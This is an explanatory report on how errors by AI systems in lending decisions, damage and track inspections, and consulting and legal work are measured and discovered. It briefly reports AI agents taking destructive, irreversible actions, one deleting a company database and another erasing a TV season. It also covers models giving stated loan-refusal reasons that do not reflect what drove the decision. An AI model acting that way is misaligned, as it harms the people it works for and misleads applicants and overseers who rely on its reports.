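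The same gap makes it hard to test a new agent on old loan files, which can show that the agent was right to be stricter than the lender but not that it was right to be more generous. Suppose an agent goes through the 1,000 applications and also approves 600, but refuses 80 people whom the lender approved and approves 80 whom the lender refused. Repayment records show whether the agent was right to refuse the first 80, but there are no such records for the second 80 because the lender never gave them loans.

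The lender could fill the gap by approving a few refused applicants at random. If it lends to 40 of the 400 and 8 repay, its best estimate is that 20% of its refusals were wrong. With so few cases, the true share could easily be anywhere from about 10% to 35%. The other 32 borrowers default, which damages their credit records and costs the lender $160,000, at $5,000 each. The lender can reduce its losses by restricting the experiment to small loans and applicants it almost approved, but it then learns little about those who were furthest from approval.

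Data from other lenders cost less. A credit bureau may be able to show that an applicant refused by one lender borrowed elsewhere and repaid. Such borrowers are not typical of everyone the first lender refused, because another lender found reason to approve them, and they may have borrowed on different terms. The method also works badly if most lenders use the same model, since an applicant they all refuse never gets a repayment record.

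A lender can also ask experienced loan officers to make a new decision on refused applications without seeing the original one. This takes days instead of years. But it measures whether the agent agrees with the officers, who also don't know whether the applicant would have repaid. If the officers and the agent both wrongly treat freelancers as bad risks, the second decision will confirm the error.

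### Reasons for a refusal

US lenders also have to explain their refusals, which lets applicants catch some errors long before any loan could default. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender to state the specific, principal reasons. Citing its internal standards isn't enough, as Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) explain in *Hidden in the Reasons*. An applicant who is told that their income is too low can check the figure the lender used and dispute it.

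With a simple scoring model, the lender can calculate the reasons for a decision. If an applicant loses 60 points for high debts and 15 for a short job history, the debts are the bigger reason. A language model writes its reason as text, and nothing guarantees that the text is faithful, which is researchers' term for a stated reason that describes what led to the decision.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the reasons that four small open models gave for refusing mortgages. They gave the models two versions of each of 8,373 applications from 2023 that lenders had refused. One version had the applicant's actual neighborhood, where Black, Hispanic or Asian residents were concentrated. The other had a mostly white neighborhood with a similar income level in the same metropolitan area. The applicant's finances were the same in both. Each model had to approve or refuse the loan and, if it refused,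 choose from nine standard reasons.

Llama-Open-Finance-8B, a model adapted for finance, often cited credit history as a reason for refusing applications, although the files contained no information about it. Among Georgia applications from mostly Black areas that it refused in both versions, it cited credit history for 52.6% when the file showed the real neighborhood and 45.9% when it showed a white one. The gap suggests bias, but the reason was unfounded in both versions. A lender that copied it into a refusal letter would lead the applicant to try to fix a problem that nobody had checked for.

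Another model, Mistral-7B, refused the two versions at nearly the same rate but gave different reasons for its refusals. For applications from Hispanic areas of New York that it refused in both versions, it chose "Other" as the reason 51.3% of the time with the real neighborhood and 7.7% with the white one. An applicant given "Other" as the reason has nothing to correct or dispute. A lender that compared only approval rates would have missed this difference.

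The models' reasons also had little in common with those of the lenders who had refused the loans. Agarwal and colleagues scored the overlap by dividing the number of reasons that the model and the lender shared by the number of different reasons that either gave. If the lender cites debt and credit history and the model cites debt, collateral and lack of cash, they share one reason out of four, for a score of 0.25. The average scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.40. Some mismatch is unsurprising, because the lenders had seen credit reports and the models had not.

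A lender can partly test whether an agent's stated reason for refusing a loan is the real one by changing the application. If the agent gives a debt ratio of 43% as its reason, the lender can lower the ratio to 30% and rerun the case with nothing else changed. If the agent now approves the loan, the ratio did affect the decision. If it still refuses, either the stated reason was wrong or some other problem was enough for a refusal. The lender can then change the other facts one at a time to find out which. These tests are inexpensive and need no repayment data, but they can't show whether a 43% ratio is a good reason to refuse someone.

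### Comparing approval rates between groups

Disparate impact means that a policy that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage. To measure it, a lender can divide one group's approval rate by another's. If it approves 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants, the ratio is 45/60, or 0.75. That is below 0.8, the threshold of the four-fifths rule, which comes from US employment guidelines. A ratio below the threshold is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't establish discrimination. Where the law recognizes disparate impact, a lender may still be able to justify a policy that serves a legitimate business need.

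The ratio can also make a large difference look small when most people are approved. For one common type of home loan in 2023, lenders refused 16.6% of Black applicants and 5.8% of non-Hispanic white applicants, according to figures that Agarwal and colleagues cite. Black applicants were therefore almost three times as likely to be refused. But if everyone else is counted as approved, the approval rates are 83.4% and 94.2%, and their ratio is 0.89, well above the threshold.

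Neither comparison accounts for differences in credit risk. The Philadelphia Fed's *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* attributes most of the racial gap in mortgage refusals to measurable risk factors such as credit scores. A gap of one or two percentage points remains, and risk factors missing from the data explain at least part of it. A lender therefore needs to compare similar applicants before it blames its software for a low ratio. The study covers human decisions and older automated underwriting systems that did not receive the applicant's race.

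The federal government has largely stopped requiring lenders to look for disparate impact outside housing. An executive order of April 2025 directed agencies to remove it from their rules and enforcement, according to NCLC, a consumer law organization. A year later, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule, effective July 21, 2026, stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognize disparate impact. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, this was the first time in nearly 50 years that the agency had taken that position, and most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed it. The CFPB had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination instead, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

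The legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) wrote in May that mortgage lenders could still face disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, and that the change does not affect state laws that recognize such claims. It expected the largest effects in credit cards, personal loans, some small business loans and car loans. Former CFPB official Brad Lipton suggested in Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* that a court could also reject the CFPB's reading of the law.

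Intentional discrimination remains illegal, but looking for direct evidence of it is a poor way to check a model. A predictive model has no stated motive, and anyone who wanted a biased one is unlikely to have admitted it in an email. Comparing results between groups can expose bias without such evidence.

### The Earnest settlement

States can still act against lenders that use algorithms, as Massachusetts did with the student loan company Earnest. In July 2025, Earnest agreed to pay the state $2.5 million to settle allegations about its lending (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). ABA Banking Journal's *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025) reports that Earnest had used algorithmic underwriting since 2014, in a three-stage process that included "knockout rules". The case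 concerns predictive models and fixed rules, not AI agents. The state also alleged that people involved in the process made arbitrary assessments of their own.

One of the disputed inputs was the Cohort Default Rate, the average rate at which borrowers from a particular college default. Two applicants with the same income and credit score could get different results because one had attended a college with a higher default rate. The state alleged that this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be refused or offered worse terms. The variable may well help predict defaults, so a lender that checked only how accurate its forecasts were could keep using it for years.

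Earnest also had a rule that automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status. The rule's effect was clear to anyone at the company who read it, unlike a bias hidden in a model.

The state alleged that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact. Such a test needs only the lender's decisions and each applicant's demographic group, so Earnest would not have had to wait to see who defaulted. Lenders outside the mortgage market usually can't ask applicants their race, but they can estimate it from names and addresses.

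Earnest also allegedly trained its models on discretionary human decisions. A model trained this way learns to predict what a loan officer would have done, including the officer's mistakes.

The state also alleged that Earnest sent applicants inaccurate reasons for refusals and so kept them from understanding their creditworthiness. Accurate reasons could have helped applicants find the other errors. The settlement requires Earnest to stop using the college default rate and the immigration rule, set written policies for its use of AI and report regularly to the attorney general. Because the case settled, no court ruled on the allegations.

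### Language models as loan officers

Most evidence about language models comes from experiments with pairs of loan files that differ only in a sign of the applicant's race. If a model consistently treats the two versions differently, something is wrong, whichever decision is correct. These experiments avoid the selective labels problem because they don't require knowing who would have repaid.

Early experiments found large racial gaps in loan approvals. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024) used real mortgage data and told the models each applicant's race. With GPT-4 Turbo, a Black applicant needed a credit score about 52 points higher than a white applicant's to have the same chance of approval. The approval gap averaged 8.5 percentage points and rose to 13.3 for applicants with low scores. Eight models from three companies showed similar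 patterns, and names and cities associated with race also produced differences.

Bowen and colleagues also found that Black and white borrowers fell behind on real loans at similar rates, so the higher interest rates that the models recommended for Black borrowers looked unjustified. The data covered only approved loans, so they don't show how often refused applicants would have fallen behind.

Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, tested five open models from 2024 and also found racial gaps. Their simplest experiment shows that the size and even the direction of a gap can depend on what the model is asked. At low credit scores, one model recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants than for white applicants, but it was also more confident about approving the Black applicants.

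More recent tests that signaled race only through names found little or no bias in lending decisions. Tripathy and Buckmann gave the open model Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage files. In each pair, one file had a name associated with white Americans and the other had a name associated with Black Americans. The model approved 27.27% of the files with white-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names, and it made different decisions on the two files in only 22 pairs. Two other models also showed no significant difference.

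But Gemma's internal activity still reflected race. Tripathy and Buckmann measured the average difference in that activity between files with white-associated names and files with Black-associated names, then amplified the difference and added it back while the model processed an application. When they shifted the activity toward the pattern for Black-associated names on 32 approved files with white-associated names, the model refused almost all of them. Shifting it the other way on refused files with Black-associated names produced few approvals. The researchers amplified the difference by as much as 40 times, so this doesn't show that Gemma discriminates in normal use. But it suggests that later training could bring the bias out, which is a reason to repeat the test after every update.

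Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, found no significant group differences in lending either, but they tested only two models on 12 loan profiles, too few to rule out a small effect. They also found a statistical mistake in their earlier draft. Each profile had six versions, and they had compared the gap between the highest and lowest of the six scores with the gap between two runs of the same version. If a model treats everyone alike and its scores vary randomly in a normal distribution, the first gap averages about 2.53 standard deviations and the second about 1.13, a ratio of about 2.25. They had reported a ratio of 2.4 as evidence of substantial bias, but nearly all of it came from comparing a gap among six scores with a gap between two.

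Neighborhoods had much larger effects than names in the study by Agarwal and colleagues. Three of the four models refused significantly more applications when the file gave the real neighborhood instead of the white one. The largest gap was in Hispanic areas of New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of applications with the real neighborhood and 34.0% with the white one. It therefore approved 45.3% and 66.0%, a ratio of 0.69 between the approval rates.

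Telling a model to be fair has had mixed results. In the experiment by Bowen and colleagues, an instruction to "use no bias" eliminated GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap and cut the gap in interest rates by 60%. Cook and Kazinnik warn that such instructions may only hide the bias. They instead adjusted the models' internal activity, which reduced gaps by a third on average. A lender can do this only if it has access to the model's inner workings.

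Agarwal and colleagues found that the wording of the instruction affected the gap in refusals. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore the neighborhood cut its average gap from 12.0 percentage points to 5.6, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. Telling Qwen2.5-7B to follow fair-lending law raised its average gap from 4.1 points to 6.8. Fairness instructions also led the models to choose "Other" more often for applicants from minority neighborhoods.

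Llama-3.1-8B was in all three of the 2026 studies. It showed no significant racial difference in lending when only the names changed, but a large one when the neighborhood changed. A lender that tested it with names alone could have concluded that it was safe to use. Missing information may explain part of the gap between these results. Tripathy and Buckmann's files included credit scores and those of Agarwal and colleagues did not, so the model may have given the neighborhood more weight. Agarwal and colleagues also used a prompt format that the models were not trained on, and told them each neighborhood's minority share. A careful lender would leave that share out, but an address could still give a model much of the same information.

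## What has happened where AI carries out inspections?

Inspections check other work. A track inspector, for example, checks whether a maintenance crew has kept the rails in line. If a machine takes over and nobody knows how many defects it misses, the railroad loses a safeguard against the crew's mistakes and introduces new mistakes from the machine.

Most AI inspection systems are image classifiers, predictive models that sort pictures into categories such as dented and undented. An AI agent could plan an inspection or write the report from a classifier's findings, but the cases below involve older kinds of system. The main system used on US railroads measures the track with sensors.

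### The arithmetic of rare defects

Inspectors usually look for something rare, which makes their work hard to check. Suppose a system inspects 100,000 items, of which 100 are defective. It catches 95% of the defects and wrongly flags 2% of the sound items.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Defective** | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| **Sound** | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| **Total** | 2,093 | 97,907 | 100,000 |

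Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms are real, or about 1 in 22. Checking every alarm is still much less work for a person than inspecting all 100,000 items, but with so few real alarms, that person may get used to dismissing them.

The five missed defects are harder to find because they are spread among 97,907 items that passed. A person would have to re-inspect about 19,600 of these for each defect found. Random sampling helps little, as with rare errors in claims, because a sample of 3,000 passed items has an 86% chance of containing none of the five.

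The share of alarms that are real depends on how common defects are:

share real = ds / (ds + (1 − d)f)

Here d is the share of items that are defective, s is the share of defects the system catches, and f is the share of sound items it wrongly flags. In the example, d is 0.001 and 4.5% of the system's alarms are right. If 5% of the items were defective, 71% of its alarms would be right. A vendor that tests its system on pictures with plenty of defects can therefore get a far higher share of correct alarms than its customers will.

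A single accuracy figure can also mislead. The system in the table is right about 98% of the time, but a system that never flagged anything would be right 99.9% of the time.

Real defects can be rare. In the first eleven months of 2024, the US rail regulator's survey vehicles recorded 8,452 faults in track geometry (the position of the rails) over 188,146 miles (Federal Railroad Administration, 2024), or about one every 22 miles. Of these, 2,203 were critical to safety, or about one every 85 miles.

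### Rental-car scanners

The car rental company Hertz began installing drive-through scanners at US airports in fall 2024. The scanners, made by the software company UVeye, take thousands of pictures of a car before and after each rental, and an image classifier looks for new damage. Employees used to check for damage by walking around the car. Hertz told CBS News that the old method was "subjective and inconsistent" (*Behind the controversial AI tech used to inspect rental vehicles for damages*).

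Some renters said the scanners were worse. In a letter to Hertz, US Senator Richard Blumenthal (2025) described a renter who returned a car on which neither the renter nor a Hertz employee saw any damage. The scanner detected a dent, and Hertz charged $195, of which $80 was for the repair and $115 was for fees. Hertz offered to accept $130 if the renter paid within a day.

Hertz billed another customer, Adam Foley, $350, including a $190 processing fee, for two small dents. It waived the charge after his complaint on LinkedIn drew national news coverage. Foley told CBS News that the charge would otherwise still stand.

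Rival companies left more of the decision to people. Some reportedly had staff review any flagged damage before billing a customer, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Mace Investigates Use of Artificial Intelligence for Car Rental Damage Assessments*. Carscoops reported that Hertz was allegedly the only major US rental company that billed customers without such a review. Avis called its process "human-led", and Enterprise said it did not use the scanners at its rental locations.

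Hertz said that more than 97% of the first 675,000 rentals it scanned had no billable damage, which means it found billable damage on at most about 20,000. These figures don't show how many of the bills were correct. If Hertz had wrongly billed 1% of the customers who returned undamaged cars, it would have sent about 6,600 wrong bills, at least about a third of the total.

UVeye's own figures don't show whether the damage its scanners flag is real. The company claims 96% accuracy but did not explain how it calculated this, according to Carscoops' *This Michigan Dealer Group Will Scan Your Car For Free With AI* (2026), and it cautions that its findings should assist a qualified technician, not replace one. Blumenthal's letter cites UVeye advertising that said the scanners detect five times as much damage as manual checks. The extra damage could be real dents that hurried employees missed,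 but it could also include shadows, which some customers believed the scanners had flagged.

Blumenthal asked Hertz for the error rates of its scanners and its employees, and for the number of claims in which an employee had seen no damage. Those claims would be a good place to start checking for errors, because Hertz could have someone re-examine the cars.

A missed dent can also lead to a false charge. If the scanner overlooks a dent at pickup and detects it at return, the dent looks new. The customer could disprove the charge with the "before" pictures, but a CBS News crew that rented from Hertz in Phoenix could not see them when it asked at the counter.

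Complaints probably undercount charges for damage that isn't there. Drivers have good reason to dispute these charges at once, but a discount for quick payment encourages them to settle. *This Is What Happens When Hertz's AI Scanner Finds Damage* (Ismail, 2025) reported on a renter charged $440 for a scuff. According to Blumenthal, Hertz's discount expired after seven days, but the company promised to answer the renter's email within ten business days.

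By May 2026 the complaints had become a concern for the whole car rental industry. *AI Can Supply The Damage Data, But Operators Must Apply The Judgments* (Romjue, 2026) describes a panel at that month's trade show as the industry's first open discussion of the subject.

### Roofs seen from above

Home insurers traditionally sent someone to look at a house, according to *The Truth About Your Roof*, a guide on the Massachusetts state website. Some now use pictures from drones, aircraft or satellites, and may cancel or refuse to renew a policy because of how the roof looks.

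Pennsylvania's insurance regulator looked into insurers' decisions based on aerial images after homeowners complained. It found that many of the images showed only discoloration, streaking or other cosmetic problems, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurers Must Physically Inspect to Confirm Damage Cited by Aerial Imagery* (2024). The state's insurance commissioner said that some "barely identify the structure of the home", according to the Pennsylvania Insurance Department's *Shapiro Administration Urges Insurers to Properly Use Aerial Imagery and Verify Damages*.

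It isn't clear how many of these insurers used AI to read the pictures. A better classifier would not have helped much with a picture that barely showed the house. The regulator looked at cases people had complained about, so its findings don't provide an error rate.

Other states have set similar limits. The Massachusetts Division of Insurance lets insurers refuse coverage when there is clear evidence of damage, but not solely because of streaks or stains. Under Kentucky's rules, a picture must be in focus and less than a year old, and homeowners can ask to see it. If a homeowner complains, the insurer may have to provide independent confirmation of the problem, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Kentucky Bulletin Regarding Satellite and Aerial Imagery for Nonrenewal Cancellation and Denials* (2026).

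A homeowner who loses coverage because a roof stain was mistaken for damage can quickly get evidence against the decision, for example by paying a roofer to look. Nobody complains about the opposite mistake, when a rotten roof looks fine from the air, so the insurer doesn't find out until the roof leaks and the owner files a claim.

### Testing machines alongside track inspectors

Federal rules require a person to look at many main lines twice a week, so US railroads could not replace their inspectors outright. The railroads wanted to replace some of these visits with automated track geometry measurement, which uses sensors on a railcar or locomotive to measure, for example, how far apart the rails are and whether one has sunk below the other. The president of the track workers' union called the technology "a glorified tape measure" in The Hill's *Railroads will be allowed to reduce inspections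 and rely more on technology*.

From 2018, six large railroads tested automated track inspection in programs that the Federal Railroad Administration approved. In each phase, a railroad ran more machine tests and could send out inspectors less often, but it had to meet safety targets before moving to the next. The agency's *Automated Track Inspection Technologies* (2023) reports that the railroads expected the programs to take 12 to 18 months, but all ran over, taking 18 to 32 months. BNSF completed all five of its phases. Canadian National ended in the third of its four phases, and CSX never cut its visual inspections below the usual legal minimum.

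The Federal Railroad Administration (2021) reported to Congress that no train had derailed because of track geometry on any of the test routes. But it found in a 2023 report that no combination of available technologies could detect every defect covered by the safety rules, so visual inspections were still necessary.

If inspectors and a machine check the same stretch of track, comparing their results can help estimate how many defects both missed, without searching the whole track again. Suppose the inspectors find 60 defects, the machine finds 80, and 48 of these are the same. The machine caught 48 of the inspectors' 60, or 80%. If it also caught 80% of the defects that the inspectors missed, its 80 finds are 80% of the total, so there are 100 defects. Together they found 92 (60 + 80 − 48), so about eight remain undiscovered.

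This works only if defects that are hard for people to find aren't also hard for machines to find. If both miss the same defects, the true total is higher than 100. The calculation also has to be done separately for each type of defect, because a geometry system cannot detect a loose fastener.

A comparison like this requires inspectors to keep working as usual. But a railroad that keeps all its visual inspections can't find out what happens when it cuts them, so the phases of the test programs mattered. In its 2023 analysis of the data, the regulator found only "potential safety benefits" and called for more evaluation. An advisory group of railroads, unions and others met 11 times without agreeing on what to do next.

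### Cutting the visits to once a week

In April 2025, the railroads' trade group asked for a waiver from the rules. In December, the Federal Railroad Administration (2025) granted part of the request for five years. In the table, a severe defect is one that requires trains to slow down by two or more of the regulator's speed classes.

| | What the railroads proposed | What the regulator allowed |
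|---|---|---|
| Visual inspections | Twice a month | Once a week |
| Time to protect trains from a defect | 72 hours, or 48 if severe | 24 hours, or immediately if severe |
| If there are too many defects | Two months before full visual inspections resume | Full visual inspections resume the next week |

The railroads must also run a machine over the track at least once a month. A qualified employee reviews the data, and someone then checks each reported defect on the track itself. These steps catch false alarms but not defects the machine missed. The remaining weekly inspections are meant to catch those.

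The limit is 2 defects per 100 miles tested, or 0.1 for severe defects. The limit for severe defects is stricter in practice when a railroad divides its routes into smaller groups. Union Pacific put about 2,200 miles of track into ten groups, an average of 220 miles each. One severe defect in one test of a group that size comes to 0.45 per 100 miles, well over the limit. BNSF put almost 24,000 miles into two groups, so it could have more than 20 severe defects in a month's test and still comply, even if many of them were close together.

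Each side has since published figures that seem to prove its case. The Association of American Railroads (2025) had said that in one test the machines found 200 times as many defects as visual inspections did. BMWED, the track workers' union, replied in *AAR Told Congress to Follow the Data. We Did* (2026) that in the first month under the waiver, people found about 3,573 defects and machines about 454. Union Pacific then reported in *What Data Shows About Modern Track Inspections and Rail Safety* (2026) that the machines had found more than 200 geometry defects on its waiver routes since March, five times as many as visual inspections had.

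These results don't necessarily conflict. Union Pacific counted only geometry defects, while the union also counted problems such as bad ties and loose fasteners. According to BMWED, 74% of the defects that inspectors find are of kinds the machines aren't designed to detect. But a count gives a minor fault the same weight as one that could derail a train, and Union Pacific said that routine maintenance could safely handle 96% of the defects its inspectors found on these routes.

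Defect rates per mile can also mislead, because inspecting the same track repeatedly can lower the rate. If an inspector covers 100 miles of track eight times and finds one defect, the rate is one per 800 miles, but a machine that finds the same defect in a single run has a rate of one per 100. During BNSF's tests, visual inspections found 0.01 defects per 100 miles, while machines combined with fewer visual inspections found 4.54 on the test section, according to The Hill. Repeat inspections might explain part of that gap, but it is large enough to suggest that the machines are much better at detecting geometry defects.

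The main disagreement is about the other defects. Mike Rush of the railroads' trade group argued that if ties rot or the stones under the track shift, the rails will move and the machine will detect it. The union answered that machines can miss a cracked rail, or several small faults that are dangerous only in combination. The trade group accepts that people are better at judging some parts of the track, such as switches. Settling the rest would require checking how many of the defects that inspectors found had already affected the machine's measurements. The union says inspectors found defects on track that a machine had recently tested, but some of those may have been of kinds the machine cannot measure, or may have developed after it passed.

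Derailments are the most important outcome, but they are too rare to settle the matter quickly. In September, Union Pacific said there had been no track-caused derailments on its waiver routes, which had been under the waiver for a little over five months. By the rule of three, zero derailments in that time is compatible with a true average as high as almost seven a year. The union counted three derailments on those routes in just over a month but didn't give their causes, so both statements may be true.

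The effect of a waiver also depends on whether the railroad actually cut its inspections. Four trains derailed near Altoona, Pennsylvania, in the first ten months of 2026, two of them after Norfolk Southern's waiver took effect there in August, but the company told the Altoona Mirror that it had not reduced visual inspections in the region (*Norfolk Southern*, 2026). Union Pacific says it inspects more often than the waiver requires, although the union says the company confirmed a cut to once a week.

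The regulator plans to decide after the first year whether to allow fewer visits. It has warned railroads that their data can't show that reducing visual inspections is safe unless they reduce them.

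## Who finds the errors, and how long does it take?

Railroads send out people and machines to look for track defects, but firms that use AI for office work often learn of its errors from outsiders, such as an academic who notices that a consultant's report credits a fellow academic with a book she never wrote.

### Outside readers

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to check whether the IT system behind its welfare penalties worked as intended. Deloitte dated its final report July 4, 2025. Seven weeks later, a journalist told the department that a welfare academic had found serious errors in the references, according to emails and letters the department released. The report cited a nonexistent book on five pages. It also gave a real article the wrong title and, according to the journalist, used it to support a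 point that didn't fit the article's argument.

Deloitte's staff had used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarize a court case. The AI wasn't an agent, and people remained responsible for the report. The department had agreed to AI tools for analyzing computer code, but it complained that Deloitte had at first blamed the errors on poor transcription without mentioning AI.

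Deloitte (2025) admitted in a letter of apology that its staff had not followed the firm's review and oversight processes. Its chief risk officer directed an independent review, and five weeks after the journalist's message the firm sent a corrected report with the same findings. Deloitte refunded about A$97,000 of a contract worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive.

Errors in a report by KPMG, another large accounting firm, took longer to come out. KPMG published a report on companies' use of AI agents in October 2025 and had withdrawn it by June 2026. The bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service and two transport operators had told the Financial Times that its descriptions of their AI use were wrong, as Constantin (2026) reports in *KPMG pulled its AI report*. (This was not the KPMG survey of US executives described earlier.)

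GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, found that only five of the 45 citations in KPMG's report pointed accurately to real sources, according to City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations*. It also judged about half of the claims those 45 citations supported to be false or misattributed. By then, trade publications and a Czech newspaper had repeated some of the report's figures. KPMG said it expects staff to check AI output against independent sources and that it was reviewing what had happened.

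Deloitte's client was paying for advice and could demand a refund. KPMG gave its report away as publicity, so fewer readers had a reason to check the footnotes, which may explain why the errors took longer to find. Other consulting firms have faced similar accusations. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a Canadian health report that cited fake studies under real researchers' names. *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations* (Cawley, 2026) reported in November 2026 that an Accenture paper contained as many as 15 fictitious citations and case studies.

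### Customers

A customer can catch errors about its own affairs that an outside reader would miss. In September 2026, Wellington's mayor, Andrew Little, said AI had written "large chunks" of a $435,000 Deloitte report on the New Zealand city council's staffing. He said the report counted some staff twice and overstated expenses by $21.5 million, according to *Wellington Council's $435K Deloitte Report Had AI Writing* (Cross, 2026). The council could check those figures against its own payroll. Deloitte said in the fine print that the report's assumptions needed validation and that nobody should rely on it for decisions. The firm had not offered a refund. These are the mayor's claims, and people also double-count without AI.

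Individual customers usually have less information. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after buying his ticket. Another page on the airline's website gave the correct rule, but the passenger learned of the mistake when the airline refused his claim. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal awarded him about C$812. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what technology the chatbot used. Anyone who got the same advice and gave up after the first refusal would have left no public record.

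### Opponents in court

The longest public list of AI errors comes from court cases, probably in part because lawyers have a strong reason to check the other side's citations and need only minutes to find out whether a case exists. Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, maintains this database of court decisions about AI-invented material, mostly citations to nonexistent cases. It had 2,334 entries by November 23, 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most entries involve a failure of human review, in which a person submitted a language model's output without checking it properly.

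Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analyzed the database in October. It counted 1,492 US entries, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Of the 587, 158 recorded a payment of more than $1. The median payment was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000, although some of these sums include the other side's legal fees.

The money at stake can be much greater than the penalties. In a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister at the High Court in London based an argument on a ruling that an AI tool had invented, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian report.

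Some invented cases get past both the opposing side and the judge. In May 2026, the Supreme Court of Georgia threw out a trial court's order and barred the lawyer responsible for the invented cases from appearing before it for six months. Charlotin's database attributes the use of AI in that case to both the prosecutor and the judge. In April, a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's decision because it relied on authorities that didn't exist.

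A false description of a real case is harder to catch, because someone has to read the case. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his filing were fake. He removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases. His firm had written rules on AI use and had trained over 200 staff, and he chaired its AI subcommittee. The judge made him pay $2,500 himself and did not penalize the firm.

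Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that AI can also write arguments that subtly hurt the client. An opponent who spots one has no reason to mention it. That leaves the client to notice the mistake, but most clients hire a lawyer because they can't judge legal arguments themselves.

### Staff and regulators

A firm's own staff are often the first who could find an error, but the public seldom hears about the ones they catch. The insurer's adjusters, for example, corrected faulty AI summaries of claims internally. If a reviewer finds a wrong payment before it goes out, nobody has to tell the customer.

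Staff may also hide the errors they find. In a 2023 Colorado case that Vaquill describes, a lawyer found a problem with his filing before the hearing, didn't tell the court, and then falsely blamed an intern. The state suspended him for a year and a day, but he had to serve only 90 days. Courts have since said they would have punished some lawyers less if those lawyers had been open about their errors. But if confessing costs $1,000 and getting caught costs $3,000, hiding the error is cheaper on average unless the chance of getting caught is above one in three. The risk of losing a license changes that calculation, at least for lawyers.

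Regulators can demand records that customers never see. Massachusetts could examine Earnest's lending rules, while an applicant saw only their own refusal. Medicare's administrators, who already had authority over Virtix as a contractor, warned it about blank decision letters within three months of the WISeR trial's launch.

Public bodies can also be late to learn of errors. Australia's Finance Department told a Senate hearing that it had learned of Deloitte's errors from media reports, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025).

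### Visible breakdowns

When an error stops a business from working, people notice it without having to look for it. In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in a week, including a six-hour failure that kept shoppers from checking out. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* reports about 120,000 lost orders from an outage on March 2 and 6.3 million from another on March 5.

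The cause was harder to establish than the damage. Amazon said only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved code written by AI. In that incident, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI agent had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Elsewhere, Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI" and blamed its systems for letting a user's error spread too far.

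A draft document for an internal Amazon meeting listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as one factor in a pattern of incidents going back months. Someone deleted the phrase before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions. Amazon reportedly required stricter reviews of critical code changes for 90 days, but denied introducing new approval rules for engineers who work with AI. The public evidence doesn't show how many of the lost orders, if any, were due to the agent.

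Some agents have caused damage directly. In April 2026, an agent in the programming tool Cursor deleted a company's database in nine seconds, according to Mallett's *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (2026). In October, an agent reportedly erased the final cut of a whole season of a Swedish reality show (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). The broadcaster postponed the premiere, and hundreds of days of production work were lost, according to TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere*.

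A slightly wrong database is harder to notice than a missing one. If the agent had changed the renewal date on 50 customer accounts, the company might have found out only when those customers' contracts lapsed, and by then it might not have connected the problem to the agent.

### What incident counts measure

Several organizations now keep lists of AI failures. The number of incidents on such a list depends on four things:

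recorded incidents = N × e × f × p

N is the number of times people use AI for a task, e is the share of uses that go wrong, f is the share of errors that somebody finds, and p is the share of found errors that become public. Suppose that over a year use triples, the error rate halves, the share of errors found stays the same, and the press covers twice the share of known errors. The list of public errors then grows three times as fast (3 × 0.5 × 2 = 3), even though the AI makes errors half as often.

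The total in Charlotin's database can be misleading. The database had an estimated 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). It more than tripled over the next eleven months, even though new cases became less frequent. Robert gives 462 new cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Those add up to 1,390, but the total rose by 1,622. The other 232 or so were probably older decisions that Charlotin found later.

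Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools, and doesn't consider invented citations a major problem given how few cases there are. The models have probably improved, but the count may also have fallen because lawyers are checking more carefully or because judges no longer bother to write about fake citations. The latest figures will rise as Charlotin finds more decisions from those months.

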